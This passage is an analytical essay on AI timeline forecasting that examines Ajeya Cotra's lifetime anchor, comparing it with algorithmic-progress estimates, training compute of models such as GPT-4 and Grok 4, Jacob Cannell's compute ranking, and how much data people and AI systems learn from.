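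Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of networks that classify photographs. They trained networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, a leading network from 2012, and recorded the compute used. The best 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

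She deliberately assumed slower progress than this. Researchers could work directly on the photograph task and measure their success, but they couldn't do that for TAI because nobody had trained it. TAI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. These are sensible reasons for caution, but 3.5 years (42 months) is slower than even the slowest rate in the survey.

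Later estimates for language models show much faster algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three of them, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress the main reason her forecast came out too late. It attributes the error partly to the photograph task, which was easy enough that researchers had already found most of the large improvements.

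With a halving time of 8 months, a 100-fold improvement takes less than four and a half years, so all the progress that Cotra allowed the lifetime anchor by 2100 would have happened by about the end of 2024. We can't be sure that this faster rate applies to TAI, since it comes from measurements of what language models can already do. But the choice of rate makes a large difference. Starting from 1e28 FLOP in 2020, six years of progress at Cotra's rate would reduce the median to about 3e27 FLOP, while halving every 8 months with no limit would reduce it to about 2e25.

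## Why did the report give the anchor only 5% of its weight?

The 5% is Cotra's probability that the lifetime anchor is right about the compute needed for transformative AI with 2020 methods. She counts the anchor as right if a training run would succeed with an amount of compute typical for the anchor, even if the training looked nothing like a childhood.

Cotra set the weights by starting with the hypothesis that requires the most compute and working down. She thought there was a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor. She gave the three hypotheses that require the least compute a combined 35%, and the lifetime anchor got the smallest share, 5%. Her total probability for training with that little compute was slightly more than 5%, because the low end of the short-horizon anchor covers some of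 the same amounts.

### Too little data for a brain-sized model

For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model that does ten times as much computation per second as the brain. The lifetime anchor's original median of 1e27 FLOP would be enough to train a model of that size on about as much text as GPT-3 learned from.

But this model would be far larger than GPT-3. In a typical neural network, each parameter takes 1 to 100 FLOP per input. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so this model would have about 1,700 times as many but would have to learn from the same amount of text.

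Cotra assumed that larger networks need more data. At the rate she used, a model 1,700 times as large needs about 400 times as much text, and training it takes about 4e29 FLOP. That is 400 times the anchor's median, even if the model gets a useful signal after every word. A longer horizon would increase the total further. If this trend holds, the lifetime anchor is probably too low.

In 2020 the evidence for the trend came mainly from language models. Kaplan and colleagues had measured it in models with 100,000 to a billion parameters, and GPT-3 extended it to 175 billion. Cotra told Filan in 2021 that a study of models trained on both images and text had since found similar scaling. She thought the trend was holding up about as well as one could have hoped, though researchers had tested it for only a year and in few settings. Applying it to a brain-sized model still meant extrapolating to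 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

Cotra saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. In the more plausible one, a much smaller model is enough. It would perform 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per second of experience, have about that many parameters, and learn from tasks that give it a signal every 1 to 10 seconds. By the same extrapolation from GPT-3, training it would take between 2e22 and 1e25 FLOP, a range that includes the lifetime figure.

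However, such a model would run at a thousandth of the brain's speed or less. Cotra thought it quite unlikely that engineers had found designs so much more efficient than the brain, because inventions usually compare badly with their natural counterparts. One exception she mentioned to Filan is solar panels, which convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost much more to make.

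She was less sceptical about training on short tasks. TAI might need abilities that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, and these could be hard to teach with feedback every few seconds. But she expected short-horizon training to automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the valuable work people do. For example, a model could learn English from the internet, then learn to predict what customer service workers say in call transcripts, and then improve from customers' ratings. A call lasts several minutes, but most of the learning might come from predicting one word at a time. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next could plausibly account for most of the compute needed to train TAI. If they are right, the short-horizon anchor becomes more likely, but the lifetime anchor also requires a small model.

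The other way is for a brain-sized model to need far less data than the trend predicts. Researchers would have to achieve this for at least one transformative task within about two to five years, perhaps by building in some of the priors that babies may inherit. Cotra knew of no plausible way to reduce the data requirement that much in that time.

The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes imagined might not follow the trend, but if nobody understood it in 2020, it would probably have arrived too late to count among the methods Cotra was considering. Byrnes guessed that researchers who understood the algorithm would need another three to six years to turn it into software that could train large models. He based this guess on deep learning, which took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to a language model with over a billion parameters in 2019.

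His scenario also assumes that people can understand the algorithm. The brain might instead learn through a complicated mechanism with no simple principles behind it. Researchers would then have to find something equivalent by automated search, which would need additional compute.

### Would a rich company already have done it?

Cotra considered the behaviour of companies major evidence against the anchor. She assumed that if a company could have trained a transformative model at a price it could easily afford, some company would have done so. None had, so the price was probably higher.

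The lifetime anchor fits poorly with this. Before any update, it implied a substantial probability that TAI needed less compute than AlphaStar, whose training cost about $1 million. It also implied a large probability that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Cotra told Filan that many people have a billion dollars to spare. If the anchor were right, investors would also have been badly undervaluing AI companies and everything those companies need for their research.

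Filan pointed out that a company might hold back if it thought TAI could cause a catastrophe. Cotra didn't expect companies to be so altruistic. A more common complaint came from people who expected TAI within about five years. They thought she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. She agreed that she was sort of ruling it out, though not absolutely.

Byrnes replied that people can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. A company could easily afford 1e24 FLOP in 2020, but it didn't have the algorithm that a child's brain runs. The absence of TAI is therefore no evidence of how much compute training would take with that algorithm.

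This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that 5% was too low, because Cotra's weights are for the methods of 2020, which companies already had. The reply matters more for her final forecast, which assumes that algorithms improve only gradually. A discovery that reduced the requirement from the short-horizon anchor's 1e31 FLOP to 1e24 would be an improvement of 7 OOM, while the forecast allows for 2 OOM for that anchor by 2100. Anyone who thinks such a discovery is likely should expect TAI sooner than Cotra did.

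The market argument also has a weakness that doesn't depend on new algorithms. A company won't pay for a training run unless it believes the run will probably work. Cotra acknowledged in the interview that companies are cautious with very large sums, and that most of the benefits of TAI might go to the rest of society. Her forecast assumed that in 2020 a company with a good chance of building something extraordinary would have spent at most $1 billion, a figure she thought was a little low. If that assumption is right, nobody would have paid for a $5 billion run even if it would have worked, and the absence of TAI is no evidence against a requirement of that size.

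### Would growth have jumped from 3% to 30%?

Technologies tend to improve fairly continuously, and weaker versions have small effects before stronger versions have large ones. Cotra argued that the lifetime anchor conflicts with this pattern. If TAI needed only a little more compute than the largest models of 2020, the value AI adds to the economy each year could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions in a very short time. World economic growth would rise from 3% to 30% without spending any time at rates like 6% or 12%. She didn't think progress was always continuous, but she would have expected AI to be worth much more already if TAI were that close.

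This argument is stronger at the low end of the anchor's distribution than at its median. If the requirement were 1e24 FLOP, ten times AlphaStar's compute, the jump would be sudden. But the anchor's median after Cotra's update is 1e28 FLOP, 100,000 times AlphaStar's compute. Companies could train many models of intermediate size on the way there, and each could speed up growth a little.

The continuity argument therefore applies mostly to the same low requirements as the market argument, and both start from the observation that AI was adding fairly little to the economy in 2020. Once Cotra has removed those requirements because of the market argument, the continuity argument gives little further reason to reduce the anchor's weight.

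### Machines need more examples than people

Cotra told Filan that researchers had trained many models on many tasks, and the models always took longer than people to learn. She inferred that training TAI with so little compute would require "a real break from how machine learning works", and there was not much time for one.

Some people had argued to her that learning to do everything a person does would be different from learning a single task. They thought that with the right curriculum, a model might pick up the basics quickly and then find more efficient ways to learn than the small adjustments engineers use to train it. She didn't find this convincing, but she gave some weight to the judgement of the people who did.

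Cotra had already increased the compute requirement 1,000-fold because of how much text GPT-3 needed, so the same evidence is no longer a reason to lower the anchor's weight. The remaining reason for doubt is that a much larger model would probably need even more data, which is again an extrapolation from existing networks.

Cotra also thought the models of 2020 might have been poor at picking up new skills because they were too small. She estimated that they should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. If she is right, we can't infer much from them about how quickly a trained model the size of a human brain would pick up a new skill. But a model that learns quickly after training may still have needed an enormous amount of data during training, and the anchor is an estimate of the compute needed for that training.

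### How much did the market argument lower the weight?

Cotra turned the market argument into numbers. She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero, since AlphaStar had already used that much. She left requirements above 1e27 FLOP alone. Between the two, the penalty falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

| Compute required (FLOP) | Approximate cost in 2020 | Share of probability kept |
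|---|---|---|
| 1e23 or less | $1 million or less | 0% |
| 1e24 | $10 million | 25% |
| 1e25 | $100 million | 50% |
| 1e26 | $1 billion | 75% |
| 1e27 or more | $10 billion or more | 100% |

In the interview she said the penalty ended at about $30 billion, slightly higher than in this table. Her assumption about spending suggests that it should have ended at $1 billion. The choice makes only a modest difference, because the penalty above $1 billion is at most 25% in the table.

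The lifetime anchor lost 30% of its distribution, which was about three fifths of the probability it had given to requirements below 1e27 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%.

A hypothesis that gave a lot of probability to something we have ruled out is less credible than before, so Cotra took these losses into account in the weights. We can undo the update to see how much difference it made. Dividing the lifetime anchor's 5% by the 0.7 that survived gives 7.1. Dividing the short-horizon anchor's 20% by 0.9 gives 22.2. If we leave the remaining 75% as it is, the total is 104.3, and

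weight without the update = 7.1 ÷ 104.3 ≈ 7%

The market argument lowered the anchor's weight by only about two percentage points. Cotra's starting weight was already low, so she must have considered the anchor unlikely for other reasons.

She calls the update "almost a factor of ~2" against the anchor, but a loss of 30% is a factor of about 1.4. A factor of 2 would require ruling out the half of the distribution below 1e27 FLOP. Even undoing an update that large would only raise the anchor's weight to about 9%.

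Cotra told Filan that she first tried giving all six anchors the same weight. If she kept 10% for the possibility that none of them is enough, each would get 15%. The market update would then reduce the lifetime anchor to about 11%. Going from 11% to 5% requires judging the anchor less than half as plausible as an average one. The trend in data requirements is the most direct support for that judgement.

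One critic was perplexed that the weight was still only 5% after Cotra had multiplied the requirement by 1,000. They suggested spreading 85% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the compute of the time and the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP. That comes to about 5% for each order of magnitude, or roughly 25% for the lifetime anchor. The 25% isn't exactly comparable to Cotra's 5%, because it covers five orders of magnitude, some of which could also be assigned to the short-horizon anchor. An even spread also ignores what researchers know about how networks learn. Still, it is a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't trust extrapolations to models 1,700 times as large as GPT-3.

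The choice of weights has little effect on the forecast's median date. Cotra found that equal weights gave a similar probability of TAI within 30 years, but quite different probabilities for the first five or ten. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that her chosen weights gave roughly a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Open Philanthropy cared most about the early years, because a good chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk, and spending it on the companies and methods that already existed.

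### Did better language models make the anchor more likely?

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3. Soon afterwards, the lifetime anchor's weight came up in an online discussion started by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah had complained that people expected him to move his forecast earlier after every impressive result, without asking whether he had already expected results like it.

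One participant answered that PaLM did change something. They no longer accepted Cotra's update against the lifetime anchor, and thought PaLM so capable that a different way of training might get much more out of the same data and compute. In that case, what was missing could be a better algorithm, as Byrnes had argued, and the absence of TAI would be little evidence of how much compute it requires. The participant added that models now often learned a task from a few examples, while earlier ones had needed many.

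Dropping the market update alone would raise the anchor's weight to about 7% and return its median from 1e28 to 1e27 FLOP. A larger change would have to come from the evidence about learning, and PaLM's ability to learn from a few examples is weaker evidence there. Another participant pointed out that bees can also learn this way. PaLM also needed to train on far more text than a person could ever read before it could do this.

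A third participant defended Cotra's low weight by arguing that if the lifetime anchor is right, evolution missed an easy way to make bees and mice into generally intelligent animals that plan far ahead. People are not usually much better than evolution at design, so AI would be a glaring exception.

Cotra estimated that a mouse's brain runs at roughly 1e12 FLOP/s, so the small model that she thought could make the anchor true would use about as much compute per second as a mouse's brain, or a tenth as much. If a model that small could transform the economy, it is surprising that evolution never produced a mouse that could plan like a person.

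But a mouse lives for about two years and can't read. A model with the same computing power can learn from 100 human lifetimes of text, so it might develop abilities that no mouse has enough experience to learn. Long-term planning may also do little to help a mouse reproduce. The participant who made the argument accepted that evolution and engineering involve different trade-offs. The argument also applies only to small models. Evolution did produce a brain-sized learner that needs one lifetime of experience, so the argument is no evidence against a brain-sized model that learns as efficiently as a person.

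The participant who had dropped the update replied that artificial networks might get more ability out of each FLOP than brains do. Their reasons were that the standard training method could be better than any that neurons can carry out, and that the internet is more varied than one person's experience.

Both sides expected better performance on short tasks, so it can't settle this disagreement. The defender of the low weight suggested looking for models that progress from short tasks to long ones, for example from single steps of reasoning to many, with unexpectedly little extra training. This is hard to judge because Cotra's framework assumes that some progress of this kind will happen, but doesn't predict how much we should see before TAI.

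Cotra had told Filan about a similar test in 2021, when she was still giving the lifetime anchor a low weight for the same reasons as in the report. She imagined training a model on a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which a good player might need an hour to solve a level and gets no score along the way. If the model learned the game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would move probability to the short-horizon anchor rather than the lifetime anchor, whose median is 1,000 times lower.

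## What does it show that AI training runs have passed the human figure?

Google announced PaLM in April 2022, less than two years after the date on Cotra's draft. Training it took about 2.5e24 FLOP, or two and a half times the lifetime figure. By July 2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 using about 500 times the lifetime figure.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
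| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 0.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6e23 | 0.9 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 50 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5e26 to 4.6e26 | 350 to 460 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 500 |

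The figure for AlphaStar comes from Cotra, and the others come from Epoch AI. PaLM is the earliest run above 1e24 FLOP in Epoch AI's list of runs on the largest clusters of processors, but a company with fewer processors could have passed that level earlier by running them for longer.

For some models the estimate is easy to reproduce. When a language model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. So

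training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

According to NVIDIA's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, the model has 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. These figures imply 8.6e23 FLOP of training compute, 14% less than the human lifetime estimate.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. The number of processors grew only 20-fold, from 10,000 to 200,000, so the remaining factor of 80 must have come from faster processors, longer runs and better use of the hardware. An older projection by Epoch AI put the largest run of 2025 at about 8e25 FLOP, but Grok 4 used six times that.

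The table stops in July 2025. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP contains none from 2026, and no estimate turned up for any closed frontier model (one whose developer keeps its parameters private) from that year. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5e27 FLOP, but companies may have used their processors for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, but that capacity covers research, training and serving customers, so it doesn't reveal the size of any one training run.

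### How sure can we be that training passed a human lifetime?

Many developers no longer publish enough detail for the simple formula, so Epoch AI estimates the compute of some of their models from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by a factor of 5. Even the better-documented cases are uncertain. Two of Epoch AI's own pages give different figures for Grok 3, so the table gives a range.

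None of this matters much for the comparison with 1e24 FLOP. Even if the estimate for GPT-4 were five times too high, OpenAI would still have used four human lifetimes of computation to train it.

The speed assumed for the brain matters far more. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range that Carlsmith found plausible, a lifetime takes 1e22 FLOP, and AlphaStar had used ten times that much before Cotra wrote her report. At 1e17 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data above that level, so on this estimate training runs passed the human figure in February 2025. At the extreme speed of 1e21 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 1e30 FLOP, and no known run has come within a factor of 1,000 of that.

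### Which version of the hypothesis did this test?

People who say that a human lifetime of computation is enough can mean different things. They can mean that 1e24 FLOP is enough with existing methods. They can mean that about 1,000 times as much is enough with the methods of 2020, as in Cotra's version of the anchor. Or they can mean that 1e24 FLOP is enough with some method, perhaps one that nobody has found.

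The claim that 1e24 FLOP is enough to train a transformative model with existing methods is false, provided that none of these models was transformative. A single failure wouldn't prove much, since the developer might have used the wrong data. But by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought used at least ten lifetimes of compute each, including models trained on text, computer code, images and video. Extra compute doesn't normally make a training method worse, so if one lifetime had been enough with any of these methods, ten should have been too. Cotra ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's compute for a similar reason, and repeating her update for the methods of 2025 would rule out everything up to about 5e26 FLOP.

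These training runs do not refute the claim that 1e24 FLOP is enough with some method. As Byrnes pointed out, no training run can test an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Existing methods might also approach that efficiency gradually. Suppose that TAI required 1e31 FLOP in 2020, which is the short-horizon anchor's median, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year. It would then fall to 1e24 FLOP by around 2035. With Cotra's limit of a 100-fold improvement, it would never fall below 1e29 FLOP.

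That leaves Cotra's own version, which has a median of 1e27 FLOP using 2020 methods. Grok 4 used half that much compute, but it used algorithms with five more years of development.

### What would Grok 4 have cost with the methods of 2020?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate from Epoch AI that algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year. On that estimate,

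effective compute of Grok 4 = 5e26 × 3^5 = 5e26 × 243 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

A developer using 2020 methods would have needed about 1.2e29 FLOP to match Grok 4, more than 100 times the anchor's original median of 1e27 FLOP. If Grok 4 was not transformative, 1e27 FLOP was not enough to train transformative AI in 2020.

Cotra's own rate for the lifetime anchor, a halving every 3.5 years, gives a different answer:

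effective compute of Grok 4 = 5e26 × 2^(5 ÷ 3.5) = 5e26 × 2.7 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

Now Grok 4 has only just reached the median, so its failure would hardly be surprising.

The evidence favours the faster rate, but the uncertainty is large. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval from about 2 to 22 months.

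| Assumed rate of progress | Gain in five years | Grok 4's effective compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 42 months (Cotra, lifetime anchor) | 2.7 | 1.3e27 |
| Halving every 22 months (slow end for Ho and colleagues) | 6.6 | 3.3e27 |
| Halving every 16 months (photograph classifiers) | 13 | 7e27 |
| Halving every 8 months (central estimate for Ho and colleagues) | 180 | 9e28 |
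| Tripling every year (Epoch AI) | 243 | 1.2e29 |

The fast end of the interval seems implausible. If the compute requirement had halved every 2 months, algorithms would have become a billion times as efficient, and Grok 4's effective compute would be above the medium-horizon anchor's median.

After Cotra's update, about 29% of her distribution for the lifetime anchor lay below 1e27 FLOP and half lay below 1e28. At her own rate of progress, these results therefore rule out about three tenths of the distribution. At a rate of tripling every year, they rule out more than half, but a long tail of larger requirements remains. The faster rate therefore refutes the claim about 1e27 FLOP, but not the anchor as Cotra drew it. What remains of the distribution is closer to the short-horizon anchor, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

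One reason to be careful with the figure of 1.2e29 is that Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text in two standard collections. If TAI depends on some ability for which algorithms have improved more slowly, the multiplier should be smaller. It could also be larger, since Astral Codex Ten reports that measured progress has been faster on harder tasks.

The other is that xAI may not have used the best algorithms of 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. In that case 243 is too high a multiplier for Grok 4, and a rival's smaller run may have had more effective compute. The claim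 about 1e27 FLOP still fails, because even a multiplier of 20 would put Grok 4 at 1e28.

The same calculation can be used to estimate how soon training runs might reach the other anchors. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. Both had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it was growing 10.7-fold. At that rate, starting from 1.2e29 in mid-2025, effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor's median in 2027 and the medium-horizon anchor's median near the end of 2030. Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas.

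### Has transformative AI already arrived?

All these conclusions assume that Grok 4 and its contemporaries were not transformative. Judging by economic growth, they were not. The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, much as it had in the years before, and growth of 30% would be obvious without a careful study.

But the growth figures show only that the economic change hasn't happened, not whether a transformative model exists. Cotra was forecasting when somebody could train such a model. Companies would then still have to build enough computers to run many copies of it and reorganise their work around them, so a model that met her description in 2026 might not affect growth figures for some time.

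To tell what passing the human figure shows, we have to look at what the systems can do. In 2020, Cotra gave scheduling, summarising papers and routine programming as examples of work for models with short training horizons. Programming tools at the time mostly suggested what to type next. One of them, TabNine, used a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 million files of code.

By 2026 AI systems could do much longer tasks than earlier systems could. Astral Codex Ten cites METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long their tasks take a person. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a day.

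Astral Codex Ten concludes that these results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but this seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". METR uses the word for the length of a task, whereas Cotra uses it for how long a model waits for feedback during training. A model could learn mostly from predicting one word at a time and still complete a task that takes a person several hours. If it did, that would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor, much as success at *Baba Is You* with little compute would have been. The actual evidence is harder to interpret, because companies now also train models on whole tasks and reward them at the end. But the effective compute in the table is below the short-horizon anchor's median, so the absence of TAI is not yet strong evidence against that anchor.

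AI research is the most important kind of work to watch because a system that can do it can help build its successors. Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that the feedback had barely begun to have an effect and that nobody had yet built AGI. It also reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI systems would start to improve themselves seriously once they could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months.

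A working month is about 20 times as long as a working day, so a system that could handle a day's work would need between four and five doublings to handle a month's. That isn't a large gap, because the length of the tasks AI can handle has been growing exponentially, and the growth sped up around 2024, when companies began to let models use more computation on each answer. The best systems seem to have fallen short of Cotra's virtual worker when Astral Codex Ten assessed them, but such assessments go out of date quickly, and a newer model may have closed much of the gap. A company can also see how much of its own research AI is doing before outsiders can. It is therefore much safer to say that TAI is absent for the models of 2025 than for those of late 2026.

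If a model from 2026 turns out to be transformative, people will probably disagree about which anchor was right, because the answer depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose its training took 2.5e27 FLOP, as the fivefold trend suggests. With six years of progress at Cotra's rate, that is equivalent to about 8e27 FLOP with 2020 methods, very close to her updated median for the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight. If algorithms instead tripled in efficiency every year, it is equivalent to about 2e30 FLOP, which is nearer to the 1e31 of the short-horizon anchor, which has 20% of the weight.

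### Do brains and networks rank by the same measure?

In 2022 Jacob Cannell proposed a much simpler model than Cotra's. He argued that the abilities of the best brains and the best artificial networks are roughly proportional to the computation they do while learning:

performance ∝ P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps. A brain's steps run from birth to maturity, and a network's run from the start of training to the end. Cannell tested the idea on 17 examples, including whole brains, parts of brains and artificial networks. These are some of them, with GPT-4 and Grok 4 added from Epoch AI's data:

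| System | Compute while learning |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (worm) | 1e11 |
| Honey bee | 1e17 |
| AlexNet (photograph classifier) | 5e17 |
| Lizard | 1e19 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| VPT (plays *Minecraft*) | 5e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 |
| Human brain | 1e25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 |

His figure for a human is ten times the lifetime figure. Spikes arrive at an average synapse about once a second, but he counts each synapse about 100 times a second, because an artificial network typically computes every connection at every step, even the inactive ones. This gives about 1e16 FLOP/s over a billion seconds.

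Cannell then extended the trend in training compute. He expected AI to become about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and about as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He thought researchers might need new algorithms but would find them once they could run experiments on this scale.

OpenAI passed his human figure with GPT-4 in March 2023, three years before the start of the window in which he expected the compute to arrive, and Grok 4 exceeded it 50-fold. If abilities were proportional to P, GPT-4 should have been somewhat more capable than an educated adult. It could beat most adults at recalling facts, but it couldn't take over an adult's job from start to finish. The model therefore failed this test as a precise ranking across brains and networks.

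Cannell also offered a looser reading, in which compute only sets a limit. On this reading, AGI is very unlikely while the largest runs are well below the brain's compute, and its probability rises as they pass through a band about one order of magnitude wide. Several orders of magnitude above the brain, compute is probably no longer what limits a project. Most of the models that Epoch AI listed above 1e25 FLOP in 2025 were still within that band, and Grok 4 was 1.7 orders of magnitude above his human figure. These results are consistent with the looser reading, and his 75% for 2032 cannot be judged yet. However, the looser reading makes fewer predictions. AGI built with 1e22 FLOP would have counted against it, but it is compatible with several more years without AGI.

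The ranking is also unreliable for networks of similar size. Inflection, an AI company, reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for its model Inflection-2.5, which would be about 8.4e24 FLOP. Its earlier model, Inflection-2, used more, at 1e25 FLOP, but did worse on a range of tests, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's comparison of Grok 4 with its smaller rivals supports the same conclusion. Such small differences don't contradict a model meant to be accurate only to about a factor of ten, but they do show that the quality of the algorithm matters as well as the amount of compute.

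We can't use most of the 33 models to test the ranking more precisely. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several of them from their test scores, so using them to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular. In Cannell's original list, the networks near the top are newer than those near the bottom, so they had better algorithms as well as more compute, and we can't separate the two effects. He also had to rank a cat and a program that plays *Minecraft* by judgement, because no common test exists for them.

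Ranking systems by effective compute would account for better algorithms. This works reasonably well for neural networks, because researchers can train an old design and a new one to the same test score and compare how much compute each needed. But nobody can do this with a brain. To place a person on the scale, we would need to know how many FLOP a network using 2020 methods would need to learn what a person learns in 32 years, which is what the lifetime anchor was supposed to estimate.

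## How much less data does a person need than an AI system?

We can compare people with AI systems more directly by the amount of data they learn from, and language is the easiest kind to count. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, supposes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to

2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 2.1e8 words

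or about 200 million words by adulthood. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen 3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 180,000 times as many. (A token is slightly less than a word on average, but that hardly matters here.) Patel puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap close to a millionfold, which requires about 200 trillion.

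*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower count for people, based on an assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 36 to 126 million by age 18. Cotra's count was much higher. Her estimate that GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of data implies 3 billion tokens per lifetime, which is what a person would read in 32 years without a break. Patel estimated that GPT-3 was trained on 1,500 lifetimes of text.

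### Does counting the senses close the gap?

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a four-year-old has already taken in more data than the largest language models. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second per fibre and by 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15e15 bytes, 57 times as much as 10 trillion tokens of text.

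The figure of 10 bytes per second is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured the signals leaving guinea pig retinas in 2006, and their results suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre in a human eye, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same things. If the second eye adds 20%, a child receives

1e6 fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2e8 waking seconds = 2.4e15 bits

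by the age of 12. Text contains perhaps 4 bits of information per token, so Qwen 3's training data held about 1.4e14 bits. The child is still ahead by a factor of 17.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on why brains and networks learn so differently, dismisses this kind of comparison because the raw stream is extremely redundant. Someone sitting at a computer sees almost the same picture from one second to the next. AI systems that process images can usually represent one with a few hundred or a thousand tokens. A person who took in one 300-token picture every waking second until age 18 would take in about 110 billion tokens. Patel's estimate for all the senses is similar, at tens to hundreds of billions.

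| What we count | Person | Qwen 3 | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to age 18 | 2e8 tokens | 3.6e13 tokens | Qwen 3, by 180,000 times |
| Words and senses, to age 18 | about 1e11 tokens | 3.6e13 tokens | Qwen 3, by 360 times |
| Raw signals from the eyes, to age 12 | 2.4e15 bits | 1.4e14 bits | The person, by 17 times |

So the answer changes by a factor of about 3 million depending on what we count. Byrnes thinks most of the sensory data isn't necessary, which would make the choice matter less. He points out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else, except at things that directly require the missing sense. He guesses that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a blind child gets at most about 2.4e13 bits from the other senses by age 12, a sixth of what Qwen 3 got from text.

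Byrnes hadn't checked the 99% figure, and he said people disagree about how to count. If touch, hearing and the sense of one's own body together carry as much data as sight, losing sight only halves the total. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also qualifies the claim about intelligence, reporting that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tests, although their reasoning is often normal. Still, people who grow up with very different amounts of sensory data end up with similar general abilities, which is hard to explain if the quantity of that data is what makes people intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading probably take in far fewer than 200 million words.

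### Hours of practice and replayed memories

The gap looks largest for single skills. Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By 2026, Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice.

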